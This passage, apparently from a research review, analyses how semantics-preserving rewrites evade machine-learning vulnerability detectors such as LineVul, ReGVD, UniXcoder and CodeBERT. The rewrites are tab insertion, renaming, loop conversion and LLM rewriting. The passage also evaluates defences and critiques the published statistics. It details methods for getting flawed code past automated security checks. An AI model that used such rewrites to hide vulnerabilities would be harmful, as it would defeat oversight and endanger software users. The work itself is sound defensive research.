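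Negating a condition evaded ReVeal 49% of the time, more than the 39% for all single edits together. That could not happen if both rates had the same denominator, so each rate apparently covers only the functions to which the edit applies. Depending on the detector, between 31% and 63% of the correctly flagged functions allowed at least one of the edits. ReVeal's 53% would then correspond to between 16% and 33% of all the flaws it had flagged. An attacker who writes the flawed code can make sure it contains a suitable loop or condition, so the 53% may still be the relevant figure.

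For UniXcoder, the tool generated nearly 29,000 versions of 178 functions in about six minutes, or roughly 160 per function. Submitting 160 versions of one function to a public repository would attract attention, but an attacker with a private copy of the detector could test them there first.

Detectors can look much more robust when results are averaged over rewrites. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four similar kinds of edit to 23,144 functions, changing one place at a time, and obtained 48,182 variants. UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average. This is consistent with the 13.5% in the table because the average includes harmless functions, and verdicts that improve cancel out verdicts that get worse, whereas an attacker keeps only the versions that work. If one rewrite in twenty hides a flaw, the average loss is 5%, but an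 attacker who can try all twenty will always evade the detector.

To find out whether the edits looked natural, Rath and colleagues asked nine students and a postdoctoral researcher, six of them experienced security researchers. All ten said they would not find such code strange in a project. Four said they would not split conditions or turn `while` loops into `for` loops that way themselves, but had seen others do it. The participants looked at short examples of each rule, not whole functions with several edits, and did not review a proposed change. The study therefore shows that the style is ordinary, but not whether a reviewer would notice the flaw in the edited code.

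### Misses, false alarms and mismatched baselines

An attacker who can see the detector's score needs fewer tries. In *AdVul*, Katoh, Pei and Xie built such an attack from even simpler edits: adding or removing tabs and blank lines, declaring an unused variable, adding redundant parentheses, and swapping operators for equivalent ones. The attack first deletes each group of three or five consecutive lines in turn and records how far the score moves. It then tries the available edits in the 5 to 20 most influential groups, keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong verdict, and repeats this up to ten times.

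LineVul initially gave one vulnerable function a score of 0.9999. Adding an unused variable, `int pxna = 0`, barely changed the score. The other two changes each added a tab, which a C compiler ignores. The first tab, placed before a `return` statement, lowered the score to 0.9943, and the second lowered it to 0.3372, well below the threshold of 0.5.

The headline success rates are 42% for LineVul, 44.5% for VulDeePecker and 67.5% for ReGVD, with fewer than two edits on average. But these rates combine two kinds of error. For each detector, the researchers attacked 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless samples that it had classified correctly:

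| Detector | Headline rate | Vulnerable samples missed after attack | Harmless samples flagged after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 42.0% | 8 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| VulDeePecker | 44.5% | 57 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| ReGVD | 67.5% | 41 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

Only missed flaws help an attacker who wants to get vulnerable code past a detector. Counting only those misses, LineVul resisted the attacks fairly well, with an evasion rate of 8%, and VulDeePecker did worst, although its overall rate was in the middle.

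Removing every tab from the test set cut LineVul's accuracy from 99.1% to 8.7%. Since only 5.7% of the dataset is vulnerable, LineVul must have flagged roughly nine in ten harmless functions, which confirms that it tends to fail by raising false alarms. That would make it useless in practice, but it would not help an attacker hide a vulnerability. Katoh and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of stripping whitespace before the detector reads the code, alongside retraining.

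Picking the runs of lines to edit at random gave the best result against ReGVD and matched the ranking methods on VulDeePecker. The attack still used the score to decide which edit to keep. Katoh and colleagues warn that larger windows and more edits raise the risk of breaking the program. For instance, an unused declaration can change what a program does if it lands between an `if` without braces and the statement that the `if` controls.

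In *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga attacked two detectors of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in someone else's browser. The detectors were VUDENC and an earlier model by two of the three researchers. They renamed telltale variables, split strings such as `<script>` into two halves joined by a plus sign, encoded payloads character by character, replaced a text search with an equivalent test, and added unused variables and pointless arithmetic.

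They report that accuracy fell from 97.8% to 59.5% for VUDENC and from 98.8% to 40.4% for the other model. However, the first figure in each pair comes from the model's original evaluation, while the second comes from 42 samples that were all vulnerable, so it is just the share of flaws caught (25 of 42 for VUDENC and 17 of 42 for the other model). Recall is the fairer comparison, and it fell from 80.8% to 59.6% for VUDENC and from 91.3% to 40.3% for the other model. The drop in recall still isn't an evasion rate, because the two evaluations used different samples and the detectors may have missed some of the 42 flaws even without rewriting.

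The edits may also change what the program does. In the demonstration script, one renaming turns `mapping_delete` into `net_client.mapping_delete`, which in Python refers to an attribute of another object. The program behaves as before only if that object exists and the attribute holds the same value. The drop in recall is large enough to suggest a real weakness, but 42 samples with no behaviour check are not enough to measure its size.

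### Handing the rewriting to a language model

Rule-based tools always produce the same rewrite from the same code. To get more variety, *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Its 19 rules cover control statements, nesting depth, names and types, and operators. A parser finds where rules could apply, and the system picks one rule at random and prompts the language model to apply it without changing what the code does. If the result passes a syntax check but the detector still flags it, the system tries again, for up to four rounds of edits.

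| Attack success rate | Big-Vul | Devign |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 72.3% | 44.2% |
| CodeBERT | 67.8% | 18.9% or 29.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 14.4% | 36.3% |
| UniXcoder | 72.1% | 27.6% |
| StarCoder2 | 81.5% | 52.9% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 65.9% | 60.3% |

CodeBERT has two figures for Devign because the paper's two comparisons disagree. The published average of 51.18% fits the lower one.

These rates are far above the earlier ones. LineVul is a fine-tuned CodeBERT, and three of the studies attacked this kind of model on Big-Vul. Rath and colleagues evaded the detector about 2% of the time, Katoh and colleagues 8% and Jung and colleagues 68%. Part of the gap may come from the test set. Jung and colleagues removed near-duplicates and very long functions, leaving 862 of 2,205 vulnerable samples, so memorised copies would have helped their detector less.

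Jung and colleagues evaded CodeBERT 49.6% of the time with one round of adding redundant brackets, the mildest edit, but the brackets themselves are unlikely to be the cause. When Katoh and colleagues added parentheses wherever they could, LineVul's accuracy stayed at 99.1%. It would have dropped by nearly three points if half the vulnerable functions had gone undetected. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole function each time, so it may also change other things, such as spacing or comments. When simply asked for a transformed version, with no rules and no mention of detectors, it already produced code that evaded CodeBERT 48.4% of the time.

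The rewriting may also change the flaw. A language model that rewrites a function with a missing bounds check might add the check, and a detector that then labels the function "not vulnerable" would be right. The syntax check can't detect this. Jung and colleagues also tested behaviour, using 160 working C++ solutions from HumanEval-X, a set of programming exercises with unit tests. All 160 still passed after one round of edits, and 149 passed after four. This is good evidence that the method usually preserves behaviour, but those programs had no known vulnerabilities, so the test can't show whether the edits preserve flaws. Without a check like the one from 2021, the 68% is best read as an upper estimate.

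Some of the rules, as written, can also change what the code does. One turns `if (C1) A1; else A2;` into a `switch` that runs A1 when C1 equals 1 and A2 otherwise. In C, any non-zero value counts as true. If the condition is `flags & 4` and that bit is set, its value is 4, so the `if` runs A1 and the `switch` runs A2. The language model may correct for this, but such errors are common. *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators* (Hort et al., 2025) reports that 23 of 39 published transformations changed the code's behavior.

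GraphCodeBERT's low rate on Big-Vul seems to contradict the finding that graphs make a detector fragile. Jung and colleagues credit the data-flow graph that the model takes as input along with the text. This is plausible, since turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop rearranges the syntax tree but barely changes the data flow. But their GraphCodeBERT caught fewer than half the flaws in Big-Vul before any attack, while the other five models caught between 64% and 97%. On Devign it was no more robust than UniXcoder or CodeBERT. And ALERT, an older attack that only renames identifiers, evaded it 52% of the time on Big-Vul.

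Whether graphs help depends on what they contain and what the attacker edits. Renaming has little effect on detectors that use only the structure of the code, but it makes token-based detectors less accurate, and a single transformation can often reverse their predictions. Results also don't always carry over between datasets, since inserting dead code can improve performance on Devign and reduce it on Big-Vul.

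### The size of the edits

The studies measure edits in different units, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Study | Size of the rewriting | What the attacker learns from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One tool transformation, which can restructure a whole function | Nothing |
| Rath and colleagues | Usually under 100 changed characters for a single edit | Verdict |
| Katoh and colleagues | Fewer than two small edits on average | Score |
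| Farasat and colleagues | Up to six kinds of edit on snippets of up to 200 tokens | Nothing |
| Jung and colleagues | About 38 changed tokens (median) after four rounds | Verdict |

Rath and colleagues' measurements are hard to reconcile. Applying one rule in many places took 319% more character edits than applying it once, and combining rules took 65% more, which still amounts to a few hundred characters. Yet they report that NatGVD doubled the number of lines on average and more than doubled cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. A few very large rewrites may dominate those averages, since splitting a condition can duplicate whole blocks of code, while swapping the sides of a comparison adds no paths. Either way, "small" describes the typical single edit better than the full set of rewrites behind the 33–53% evasion rates.

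In more than half of the cases where a NatGVD rule had any effect, applying it throughout the function evaded detection less often than applying it once. Against ReVeal, for example, turning one `for` loop into a `while` loop worked 37% of the time, while converting several worked 27% of the time. Rewriting `k += 3` as `k = k + 3`, one of the smallest edits, was the most efficient per changed character.

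Jung and colleagues come closest to comparing attacks that make edits of equal size. They limited their language-model attack to four rounds so that it would change roughly as many tokens as four older attacks, which mostly rename identifiers or insert dead code. Against CodeBERT on Big-Vul, the older attacks succeeded between 1% and 13% of the time, compared with 68% for the language model's rewrites. If even half of the language model's successes are genuine, the kind of edit matters much more than the number of tokens changed.

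### From existence to frequency

In all of these experiments, researchers start with a known flaw and search for a rewrite that gets it past a detector. A single valid success proves that such a rewrite exists for that function and that model. The published rates measure how often a search succeeded with the functions, edits and number of tries the researchers chose. They don't measure how often real attackers rewrite code this way, because every attacker in these studies was a researcher. Estimating that would require flawed code that real attackers had submitted.

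A low evasion rate does not prove that a detector is safe. Results can vary, as they do for CodeBERT on Big-Vul, and an attacker can choose which flaw to plant. If an attacker has ten flaws to choose from, and each has an independent 13.5% chance of evading the detector (the rate Rath and colleagues measured for UniXcoder), the probability that at least one gets through is about 77%.

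## Experiments that train on rewritten code

The obvious way to harden a detector is to rewrite vulnerable code, add the new versions to the training set and retrain the detector. Rath and colleagues tried this with ReGVD, one of the graph networks that their NatGVD attack had evaded. They took 400 vulnerable functions that ReGVD had flagged correctly, set 40 aside for testing and generated 24,835 rewritten versions of the other 360. They then added growing shares of these versions to the training data. Before retraining, NatGVD evaded the detector on 47.5% of the test functions. Adding 85% of the new versions worked best, enlarging the training set from 21,854 to 42,963 samples and cutting the evasion rate to 7.5%.

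With 40 test functions, these rates correspond to 19 evasions before retraining and 3 afterwards. A drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the final rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. Rath and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best share by comparing results on these same 40 functions, so the 7.5% is probably somewhat too low.

The added training data is a bigger concern. NatGVD rewrites only vulnerable functions, so 49% of the enlarged training set consisted of variants of the same 360 flawed functions. A detector can fit such a set by learning to recognise flaws in rewritten code, but also by flagging more code of every kind or by learning patterns the rewriting tool introduces, such as new variables named `temp_0` and `temp_1`. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because all 40 test functions were vulnerable too,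 and Rath and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the retrained detector.

The method is data augmentation, although Rath and colleagues call it adversarial training. They use "adversarial example" for any vulnerable function that NatGVD has rewritten, and they describe no step that keeps only the versions ReGVD got wrong. The test was more demanding than the training, because a function counted as an evasion if ReGVD missed any one of its versions, and NatGVD had produced about 70 versions per function for the training set. The 7.5% is therefore a worst case over many versions, although the same rules generated those versions and the training data.

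### Effects on unmodified code

Two members of the NatGVD team had already measured how such retraining affects clean performance, using almost the same rewriting rules. In *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024) rewrote the functions in Big-Vul and fine-tuned four code models on the result, but did not attack the models afterwards. They generated 3.2 million new functions in 33 hours but used only a small part of them in the main experiment.

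The original training set had 7,631 vulnerable functions and as many harmless ones. In one variant, Qi and colleagues tripled the vulnerable half by rewriting and filled up the harmless half with other functions from Big-Vul. In another, they tripled both halves by rewriting. They report precision and recall, and since the test set was half vulnerable and half harmless, the false-positive rate follows from these:

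false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table gives the share of flaws each model caught, followed by the share of harmless functions it flagged.

| Model | Original training set | Vulnerable code rewritten | Both kinds rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 48.0% / 14.5% | 51.2% / 9.8% | 71.9% / 20.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 33.8% / 7.4% | 36.8% / 4.8% | 66.7% / 20.0% |
| UniXcoder | 66.6% / 17.2% | 50.4% / 7.1% | 67.1% / 17.0% |
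| PDBERT | 63.5% / 16.2% | 63.7% / 14.3% | 61.3% / 13.7% |

After training on rewritten code of both kinds, GraphCodeBERT caught twice as many flaws, but it also flagged nearly three times as much harmless code. Its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.3%, so it got better at telling the two apart, but part of the increase in flaws caught came from flagging more code overall. The large gains by type of flaw call for the same caution, because they count only the flaws caught and leave out false alarms. For use-after-free errors, where a program uses memory it has already released, the share caught rose from 18.2% to 60.6% on 33 test samples.

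When only the vulnerable code was rewritten, all four models flagged less harmless code than before, and UniXcoder's recall fell by 16 points. The way Qi and colleagues balanced the classes probably explains this. They added variants of vulnerable functions already in the set, but the harmless functions they added were new. The models therefore trained on three times as many different harmless functions but no new flaws, and became less likely to flag any code. ReGVD's retraining lacked this offsetting effect because Rath and colleagues added about 21,000 vulnerable samples and no harmless ones.

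UniXcoder and PDBERT gained almost nothing from either variant. Qi and colleagues suggest that these two had already learned about program structure in pretraining, where UniXcoder reads syntax trees and PDBERT predicts which statements depend on each other. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* gives a related explanation for why UniXcoder's average performance held steady on rewritten code while most other models got worse. In part of its pretraining, UniXcoder learns to give similar representations to different views of the same code. Neither study tested its explanation by removing the relevant part of the pretraining.

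The kind of rewrites added to the training data may also matter. Qi and colleagues split Big-Vul at 2017 so that GraphCodeBERT was tested on newer flaws than those it had trained on. Its accuracy was 59.1% without augmentation and 67.2% with their natural edits. With the same number of added samples from SARD, whose artificial programs contain conditions that are always true and statements that do nothing, accuracy was 58.7%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural style of the SARD code. But SARD programs differ from real software in much more than style, so the comparison can't show that dead code is useless as training material.

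Between them, these two studies found that augmentation can reduce evasion and that it can improve clean performance. A detector in use would need both, but neither study showed both for the same detector.

### Cleaning the input

Katoh and colleagues tested two defences for LineVul, measuring both accuracy and attack success. They reran their search on each hardened model so the attack could adapt to the model's new scores.

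One defence that Katoh and colleagues tested strips whitespace from the code before the detector reads it. After they retrained LineVul on the stripped code, the attack succeeded 28.5% of the time, down from 42.0%, and needed 2.00 edits on average instead of 1.83. The other defence adds rewritten copies of 100 randomly chosen training functions, which lowered the success rate to 24.0%. They call this second defence adversarial training, but they applied the edits without regard to the model's errors, so it is also augmentation. Copies of 100 functions helped surprisingly much, given that the whole dataset has 188,636. LineVul had relied heavily on tabs, and perhaps a few examples were enough to reduce that reliance.

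If two versions of a function differ only in their tabs and blank lines, cleaning the input gives the detector the same text for both, so it must return the same verdict whatever its weights are. Retraining only makes the model more likely to ignore such differences. However, each kind of edit needs its own cleaning step. Assuming that the cleaning was thorough, the attacks that still succeeded used the remaining edits: unused variables, extra parentheses and swapped operators. A further step could delete unused variables, but Katoh and colleagues point out that an attacker could then put the dead code behind a condition, where automatic tools have more trouble finding it.

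The success rates combine missed flaws with false alarms, and Katoh and colleagues don't separate the two for the hardened models. Only 8 of the 84 successful attacks on the original LineVul hid a flaw. Attacks succeeded 57 times out of 200 after the whitespace defence and 48 times after retraining. Even if the defences prevented all 8 evasions, most of the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The number of hidden flaws could equally have risen. These results are therefore good evidence that both defences make LineVul more stable, but they can't show that its evasion rate fell.

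Clean accuracy fell from 99.11% to 98.82% with the whitespace defence and to 99.05% after retraining. Katoh and colleagues consider this no real loss, but only 5.7% of the functions are vulnerable, so a model that never flagged anything would reach 94.3%. The whitespace defence raised wrong verdicts from 8.9 to 11.8 per 1,000 functions, an increase of about a third.

### How ZigZag trains a detector

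Li and colleagues tried plain retraining in 2021 and found it inadequate. They think it leaves many functions close to the detector's decision boundary, where a small change can flip its prediction. They illustrate this with a drawing but don't measure it. Their alternative, ZigZag, uses two classifiers with boundaries far apart, so that a function near one boundary is unlikely to be near the other.

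ZigZag divides a detector into a feature generator F, which turns code into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a score. It uses two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, which share the feature generator and have the same structure but start from different random weights. The defender also prepares a pool of rewritten training programs. In the main experiment, the pool was made with three of the eight transformations that Li and colleagues had used in their attacks.

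Training begins with the original programs only. ZigZag adjusts all three parts until both classifiers label almost all of these programs correctly:

```
minimise over F, C₁, C₂:   L₁(X) + L₂(X)
```

X is the set of original training examples, and L₁ and L₂ are the average losses of the two classifiers. The loss is the same as in ordinary training.

ZigZag then freezes the feature generator and pushes the classifiers apart. It looks through the rewritten examples for hard ones, which at least one of the classifiers gets wrong. While keeping both classifiers accurate on the original programs, it makes their scores for the hard examples as different as possible:

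```
minimise over C₁, C₂:   L₁(X) + L₂(X) − average over hard x′ of | c₁(x′) − c₂(x′) |
```

Here c₁(x′) and c₂(x′) are the two scores for a rewritten example x′. Suppose the rewritten `sum_header` scores 0.45 with C₁ and 0.35 with C₂. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4, so C₂ misses the flaw and the example is hard. After this step the scores might be 0.6 and 0.1. The difference has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, and the function now lies between the boundaries of C₁ and C₂, which are far apart.

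Next, ZigZag freezes the classifiers and retrains the feature generator on all the rewritten examples until the classifiers agree again:

```
minimise over F:   average over rewritten x′ of | c₁(x′) − c₂(x′) |
```

The boundaries are now fixed, so training F can only remove the disagreement by changing the features of `sum_header` until they fall outside the gap. ZigZag repeats the last two steps, for eight rounds in this experiment. If this works, F gives similar features to a function and its rewritten versions.

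The last formula does not specify which way F should move the function. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 satisfy it perfectly, but so do 0.1 and 0.1, in which case both classifiers miss the flaw. The correct label affects this step only indirectly, because a function that both classifiers get wrong still counts as hard, so the next round pushes the classifiers apart on it again and gives F another chance to move it to the right side. The formula also does not require F to keep the original programs apart. In practice the detector remained accurate on them, so this weakness did not cause the training to fail.

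In each round, ZigZag concentrates on the rewrites that the current model gets wrong, which makes it a form of adversarial training. But it chooses them from a fixed pool that the defender creates at the start, and never searches for harder ones. Li and colleagues call retraining on the whole pool without this selection "conventional adversarial training", although it is plain data augmentation.

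### Two scores and one verdict

A detector with two classifiers needs a rule for combining their scores, and Li and colleagues don't give one. They write that an attack must fool both classifiers, but also that ZigZag changes only the training and that the hardened detector has the same detection phase as the ordinary detector, which has a single classifier.

The missing rule matters most when the classifiers disagree. With scores of 0.6 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, a detector that needs only one vote would flag the function. A detector that averages the scores would get 0.35 and not flag it, and one that needs both votes wouldn't flag it either. Only the one-vote rule forces an attacker to fool both classifiers to hide a flaw, but it would also let either classifier raise a false alarm alone. The hardened detector took 0.032 seconds per example instead of 0.029, which would fit a second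 classifier running at the end but doesn't show what happens to the second score.

### What ZigZag adds to plain retraining

Li and colleagues tested the hardened detectors on the same mixture of original and rewritten programs that they had used in their attacks. For SySeVR, the detector that reads program slices, they compared three ways of training:

| | Original programs only | Plain retraining | ZigZag |
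|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 68.1% | about 32% | 19.2% |
| False-positive rate | 19.9% | 15–16% | 8.4% |
| F1 | 35.7% | 69.8% | 81.7% |
| Training time | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 11.5 hours |

The scores for plain retraining are approximate because Li and colleagues state them only as differences from the other two columns, and the two differences don't always give the same score. They put the false-negative rate 35.6 points below the original detector's, which gives 32.5%, and 12.9 points above ZigZag's, which gives 32.1%. For the false-positive rate, the same calculations give 16.0% and 15.3%, a gap too large to come from rounding. The two calculations agree only for F1.

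These small gaps don't affect the main finding that most of the protection against missed flaws came from having rewritten code in the training set. ZigZag reduced the false-negative rate by 48.9 points, and plain retraining alone reduced it by 35.6, so a defender would get most of the benefit without the two classifiers. Plain retraining helped less with false alarms. It lowered the false-positive rate by about 4 points, compared with 11.5 for ZigZag, so about two thirds of that improvement is specific to ZigZag or to the longer training.

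Both error rates fell, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more code. On unmodified code, the hardened SySeVR missed slightly more flaws than before (10.9% instead of 9.9%) but flagged much less harmless code (2.2% instead of 7.0%).

The three detectors that read whole functions did less well. ZigZag roughly halved their error rates, but the best of them still missed 21.1% of the flaws and flagged 16.8% of the harmless code. Hardening also made two of them worse at finding flaws in unmodified code. The recurrent network that reads tokens missed 16.5% of those flaws, up from 12.0%, and the one that reads syntax trees missed 14.5%, up from 12.4%.

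Li and colleagues also ran three conventional tools on the same programs. Checkmarx, a commercial rule-based scanner, missed 58.5% of the flaws and flagged 38.6% of the harmless code. Flawfinder, a simpler one, did worse on both measures. VUDDY, which looks for near-copies of known vulnerable functions, missed 93.2% of the flaws. The comparison favours ZigZag, which had trained on programs from the same collection and on output from the same rewriting tool, while Checkmarx and Flawfinder relied only on general rules. Li and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest F1 and don't mention using a separate set of programs to choose them. If they chose by the test results, all the scores for the learned detectors are a little too good.

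### Nineteen flaws in real software

A false-negative rate of 19.2% is an average over many programs, most of them rewritten in a way the attacker did not choose for its effect on the detector. For FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL, Li and colleagues list the detection result for each rewritten form of each flaw, so the average can be compared with the worst case.

Nineteen flaws in these programs had evaded the original SySeVR in at least two rewritten forms each, for a total of 73 evasive forms. The hardened detector caught 54 of the 73, or 74%. It caught each of the 19 flaws in at least one form, so Li and colleagues report that it detects all 19. But 12 of the flaws still evaded it in at least one form, so an attacker who tried every form on the list could have hidden 63% of them.

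CVE-2017-6469, a flaw in Wireshark, shows how this happens. Five of the eight transformations had hidden it from the original detector. The hardened detector caught it under four of these five, so its average detection rate for this flaw was high, at 80%. But an attacker who can test the code beforehand could still hide the flaw by using the fifth.

The 12 failures are about what we would expect if the detector's mistakes fell randomly across the forms. If it had a 74% chance of catching each form, independently of the others, it would catch every form of about 6 of the 19 flaws. It did so for 7. On that assumption, an attacker with ten evasive forms of a flaw would have a 95% chance of finding one that works. Independence is only a rough guide with so few flaws, but it explains how a detector with a respectable average can still give weak protection.

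The function-level detectors did worse. Li and colleagues list 30 cases in which a flaw had evaded one of the three, and in 26 of these the hardened version still missed at least one form. All of these counts are minimums, because the list covers only forms that had evaded the original detectors and so omits any that the original caught but the hardened version missed. The attacker also never combined transformations.

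Some of the failures involved transformations that the defender had not trained on, which the next section covers. But in three of the 19 forms that the hardened SySeVR missed, the attacker had used a transformation from the training pool.

### Attackers that respond to the defence

Li and colleagues chose their eight transformations before they hardened any detector, so their attacker never adapted to ZigZag. They acknowledge that these transformations change a lot of code at once and that nobody knows whether ZigZag would resist small edits. Rath, Katoh and their colleagues later used small edits to attack other detectors.

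Testing against a fixed attack can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose that 8 of the 8,000 possible rewrites of a function evade a detector, and the defender retrains it on those 8. The new model may catch them all, but its weights have changed and it may now miss 8 different ones. The evasion rate on the old rewrites would then be zero, even though an attacker who searched again would succeed as easily as before.

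This limits what can be concluded from a newer experiment that chooses its training samples well. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) introduces Strike, an attack that combines renaming with changes to a program's structure, and uses it to fine-tune several kinds of code model. For each training input, the procedure keeps a rewrite that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that moved the attack's score furthest in the attacker's favour. The chosen sample is a reasonable estimate of the worst rewrite, and much closer to the robust objective than random copies are. The fine-tuned vulnerability detectors resisted rewrites from all the attacks in the comparison better than detectors fine-tuned on the other attacks' samples, and they kept their performance on unmodified code.

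That is useful evidence, because training on one attack's output often protects only against that attack. In the same study, some models for clone detection (recognising two pieces of code that do the same thing) did best against the attack they had trained on. The test measured whether protection carries over from one attack to another, but it used fixed sets of rewritten code, so none of the attacks could search for the new model's weak points.

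Retraining a model on an attack's own samples doesn't always make it more robust. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) describes Kelpie, an attack on models that compare functions in compiled programs. Kelpie changes a function so that the model matches it to a different one that the attacker has chosen, which can hide a vulnerable function. The effect of retraining on Kelpie's output varied sharply across the three models tested, and only certain architectures, such as the graph network GMN, became much more robust. Compiled code lacks the variable names and layout that source-code detectors often rely on, so the result may not carry over directly to those detectors. It is still a reason not to assume that what worked for ReGVD would work for any detector.

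*VISION* (2025) tries to correct the cause of the problem, a detector's reliance on features unrelated to the flaw. It trains a graph network on functions together with their counterfactuals, versions altered by a large language model and meant to have the opposite label. This resembles training on `sum_header` with and without its length check. Pairwise accuracy, which measures how well the detector handles such pairs, rose from 4.5% to 95.8%. Accuracy on the detector's worst-performing group of samples rose from 0.7% to over 85%.

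The starting values show that the ordinary detector had learned little about the flaws themselves. The gains are harder to interpret, because if the language model leaves a recognisable style in the code it alters, the detector could learn to tell the halves of a pair apart by that style. Both scores measure only whether the detector can tell a flaw from its repair. A robust detector also needs a different skill, recognising the same flaw after a hostile rewrite.

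*Peer Pressure* (October 2026) comes closest to the full min-max objective. It trains attackers and defenders against each other, using large language models for both. The attacker, Red, writes a patch that works but hides a weakness. The defender, Blue, reviews the patch as a code reviewer would, and must both flag it and identify where the weakness enters and where it takes effect. A model that flagged everything would therefore get little reward, because it would have no correct locations to point to.

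All the rewards depend on building and running the code, which can reveal when Red has accidentally repaired the weakness or broken the program. Jung and colleagues' syntax check left this problem unsolved. Catching these cases keeps the trainer from teaching Blue to flag harmless code.

However, training two models against each other is unstable. A single pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which neither side learns anything new, so the method trains populations of attackers and defenders. Blue's reward is also a misleading measure of progress, because it rises both when Blue improves and when Red stops finding new tricks. *Peer Pressure* therefore tests Blue against an outside attacker that takes no part in the training, and against Red models from earlier rounds. Neither gets weaker when the current Red stalls, and the earlier models also show whether Blue has forgotten how to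 catch old tricks.

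## Tests on kinds of rewriting left out of training

Developers can't foresee every way of rewriting a program, so hardening a detector against some kinds of rewriting is much more useful if it also protects against others. Researchers can check this with a held-out transformation, which they use in testing but leave out of training. Two studies that did so reached opposite results. One found that training on a transformation gave no protection against different ones. The other found that ZigZag, the method with two classifiers, protected detectors against held-out transformations almost as well as against those used in training.

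### Training on one transformation and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six pretrained transformers: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart. They used 11 code transformations. Some rename the function or its parameters, reorder the parameters, or move the body into a separate function. Others insert whitespace, comments or code that never runs, and one pastes code from the training set into a comment. The eleventh applies one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function.

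For each of 11 transformations, Risse and Böhme rewrote the whole training set, trained a model on it, and tested that model on code rewritten with each of the 11. This gives 11 matched pairs and 110 mismatched pairs for every model and dataset. They measured accuracy on Devign and F1 on the dataset published with VulDeePecker. The table shows averages over the six models.

| | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
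|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unmodified test code | 0.657 | 0.872 |
| Change when only the test code is rewritten | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Change after training on the same transformation | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Change after training on a different transformation | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training on the same transformation restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Models trained on a different transformation did slightly worse on average than models trained on ordinary code. On Devign's test set of about 2,700 functions, the ordinary models made about 68 fewer correct verdicts after the code was rewritten, and models trained on a different transformation made about 19 fewer still.

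Risse and Böhme describe the additional losses as 30.2% and 77.5%. These percentages overstate the harm because they average ratios between small numbers. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's F1 fell by 0.006 with ordinary training and by 0.020 after training on a different transformation, which counts as an increase of more than 200% in the average. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa had the largest losses with ordinary training, 0.093 and 0.082, and both did slightly better after training on a different transformation. The average drop in F1 grew by only about 37%. On Devign, all six models got a little worse, so the lack of benefit there is consistent, even if the harm is small. An earlier version, the preprint *Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), covered three of the models and reported losses of 35.7% and 97.4%, also by averaging ratios.

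Only missed flaws matter for evasion, and these increased on VulDeePecker but not on Devign. On Devign the lost accuracy came from false alarms. After training on a different transformation, the false-positive rate on rewritten code was 5.3 points above its starting value, but recall was also 2.3 points higher. On VulDeePecker the false-positive rate barely changed. Rewriting raised CodeBERT's false-negative rate there by 9.0 points after ordinary training, 0.4 points after training on the same transformation and 10.3 points after training on a different one. For GraphCodeBERT the increases were 15.3, 0.5 and 10.1 points, so training on a different transformation gave some protection to GraphCodeBERT but none to CodeBERT.

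This breakdown is only rough, because each published figure seems to be the best of ten rounds of training, picked separately for each metric. For example, UniXcoder's recall of 0.787 and precision of 0.717 on Devign would give an F1 of 0.75, but its published F1 is 0.68.

The way Risse and Böhme built their training sets may explain the extra loss. As they define augmentation, the rewritten functions replace the originals instead of being added to them. A model might therefore be trained only on functions with an inserted comment and then tested on functions without one. An appendix to the study supports this explanation. A different transformation lowered the accuracy of the retrained models about as much as that of the ordinary ones, relative to each model's own score on unmodified code. Retraining gave the models no protection against that transformation, but it probably did not make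 them more fragile either. It may just have made them slightly worse at ordinary code.

Training on a mixture of transformations worked better. Risse and Böhme left out one transformation, applied a random choice of the others to each training function, and tested on the omitted one. On Devign this recovered part of the lost accuracy, but less than training on the test transformation itself. They had expected some recovery because several transformations are similar. For example, two of them insert comments, so a model trained without one can still see inserted comments from the other.

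Other studies also suggest that protection carries over between close variants. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that training on variable names chosen using gradients made models more robust to random names. According to Risse and Böhme, Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues compared renaming with statement insertion in 2022 and found that training on either one protected against it better than training on the other did.

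### Adversarial training against a held-out transformation

Risse and Böhme chose the rewrites for their augmented training sets without regard to the model's errors. In the preprint, they also tried adversarial training with the method from *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, which inserts the declaration of an unused variable and picks the variable's name to raise the model's loss as much as possible. They then tested the models on the 11 ordinary transformations. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training changed average accuracy by 0.002 for VulBERTa, −0.014 for CoTexT and 0 for PLBart.

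We would expect this from the robust objective, because its maximum covers only the permitted rewrites, which here were different names for an unused variable. The training doesn't reward a model for handling reordered parameters. A model might still learn to ignore irrelevant code in general, but these three did not.

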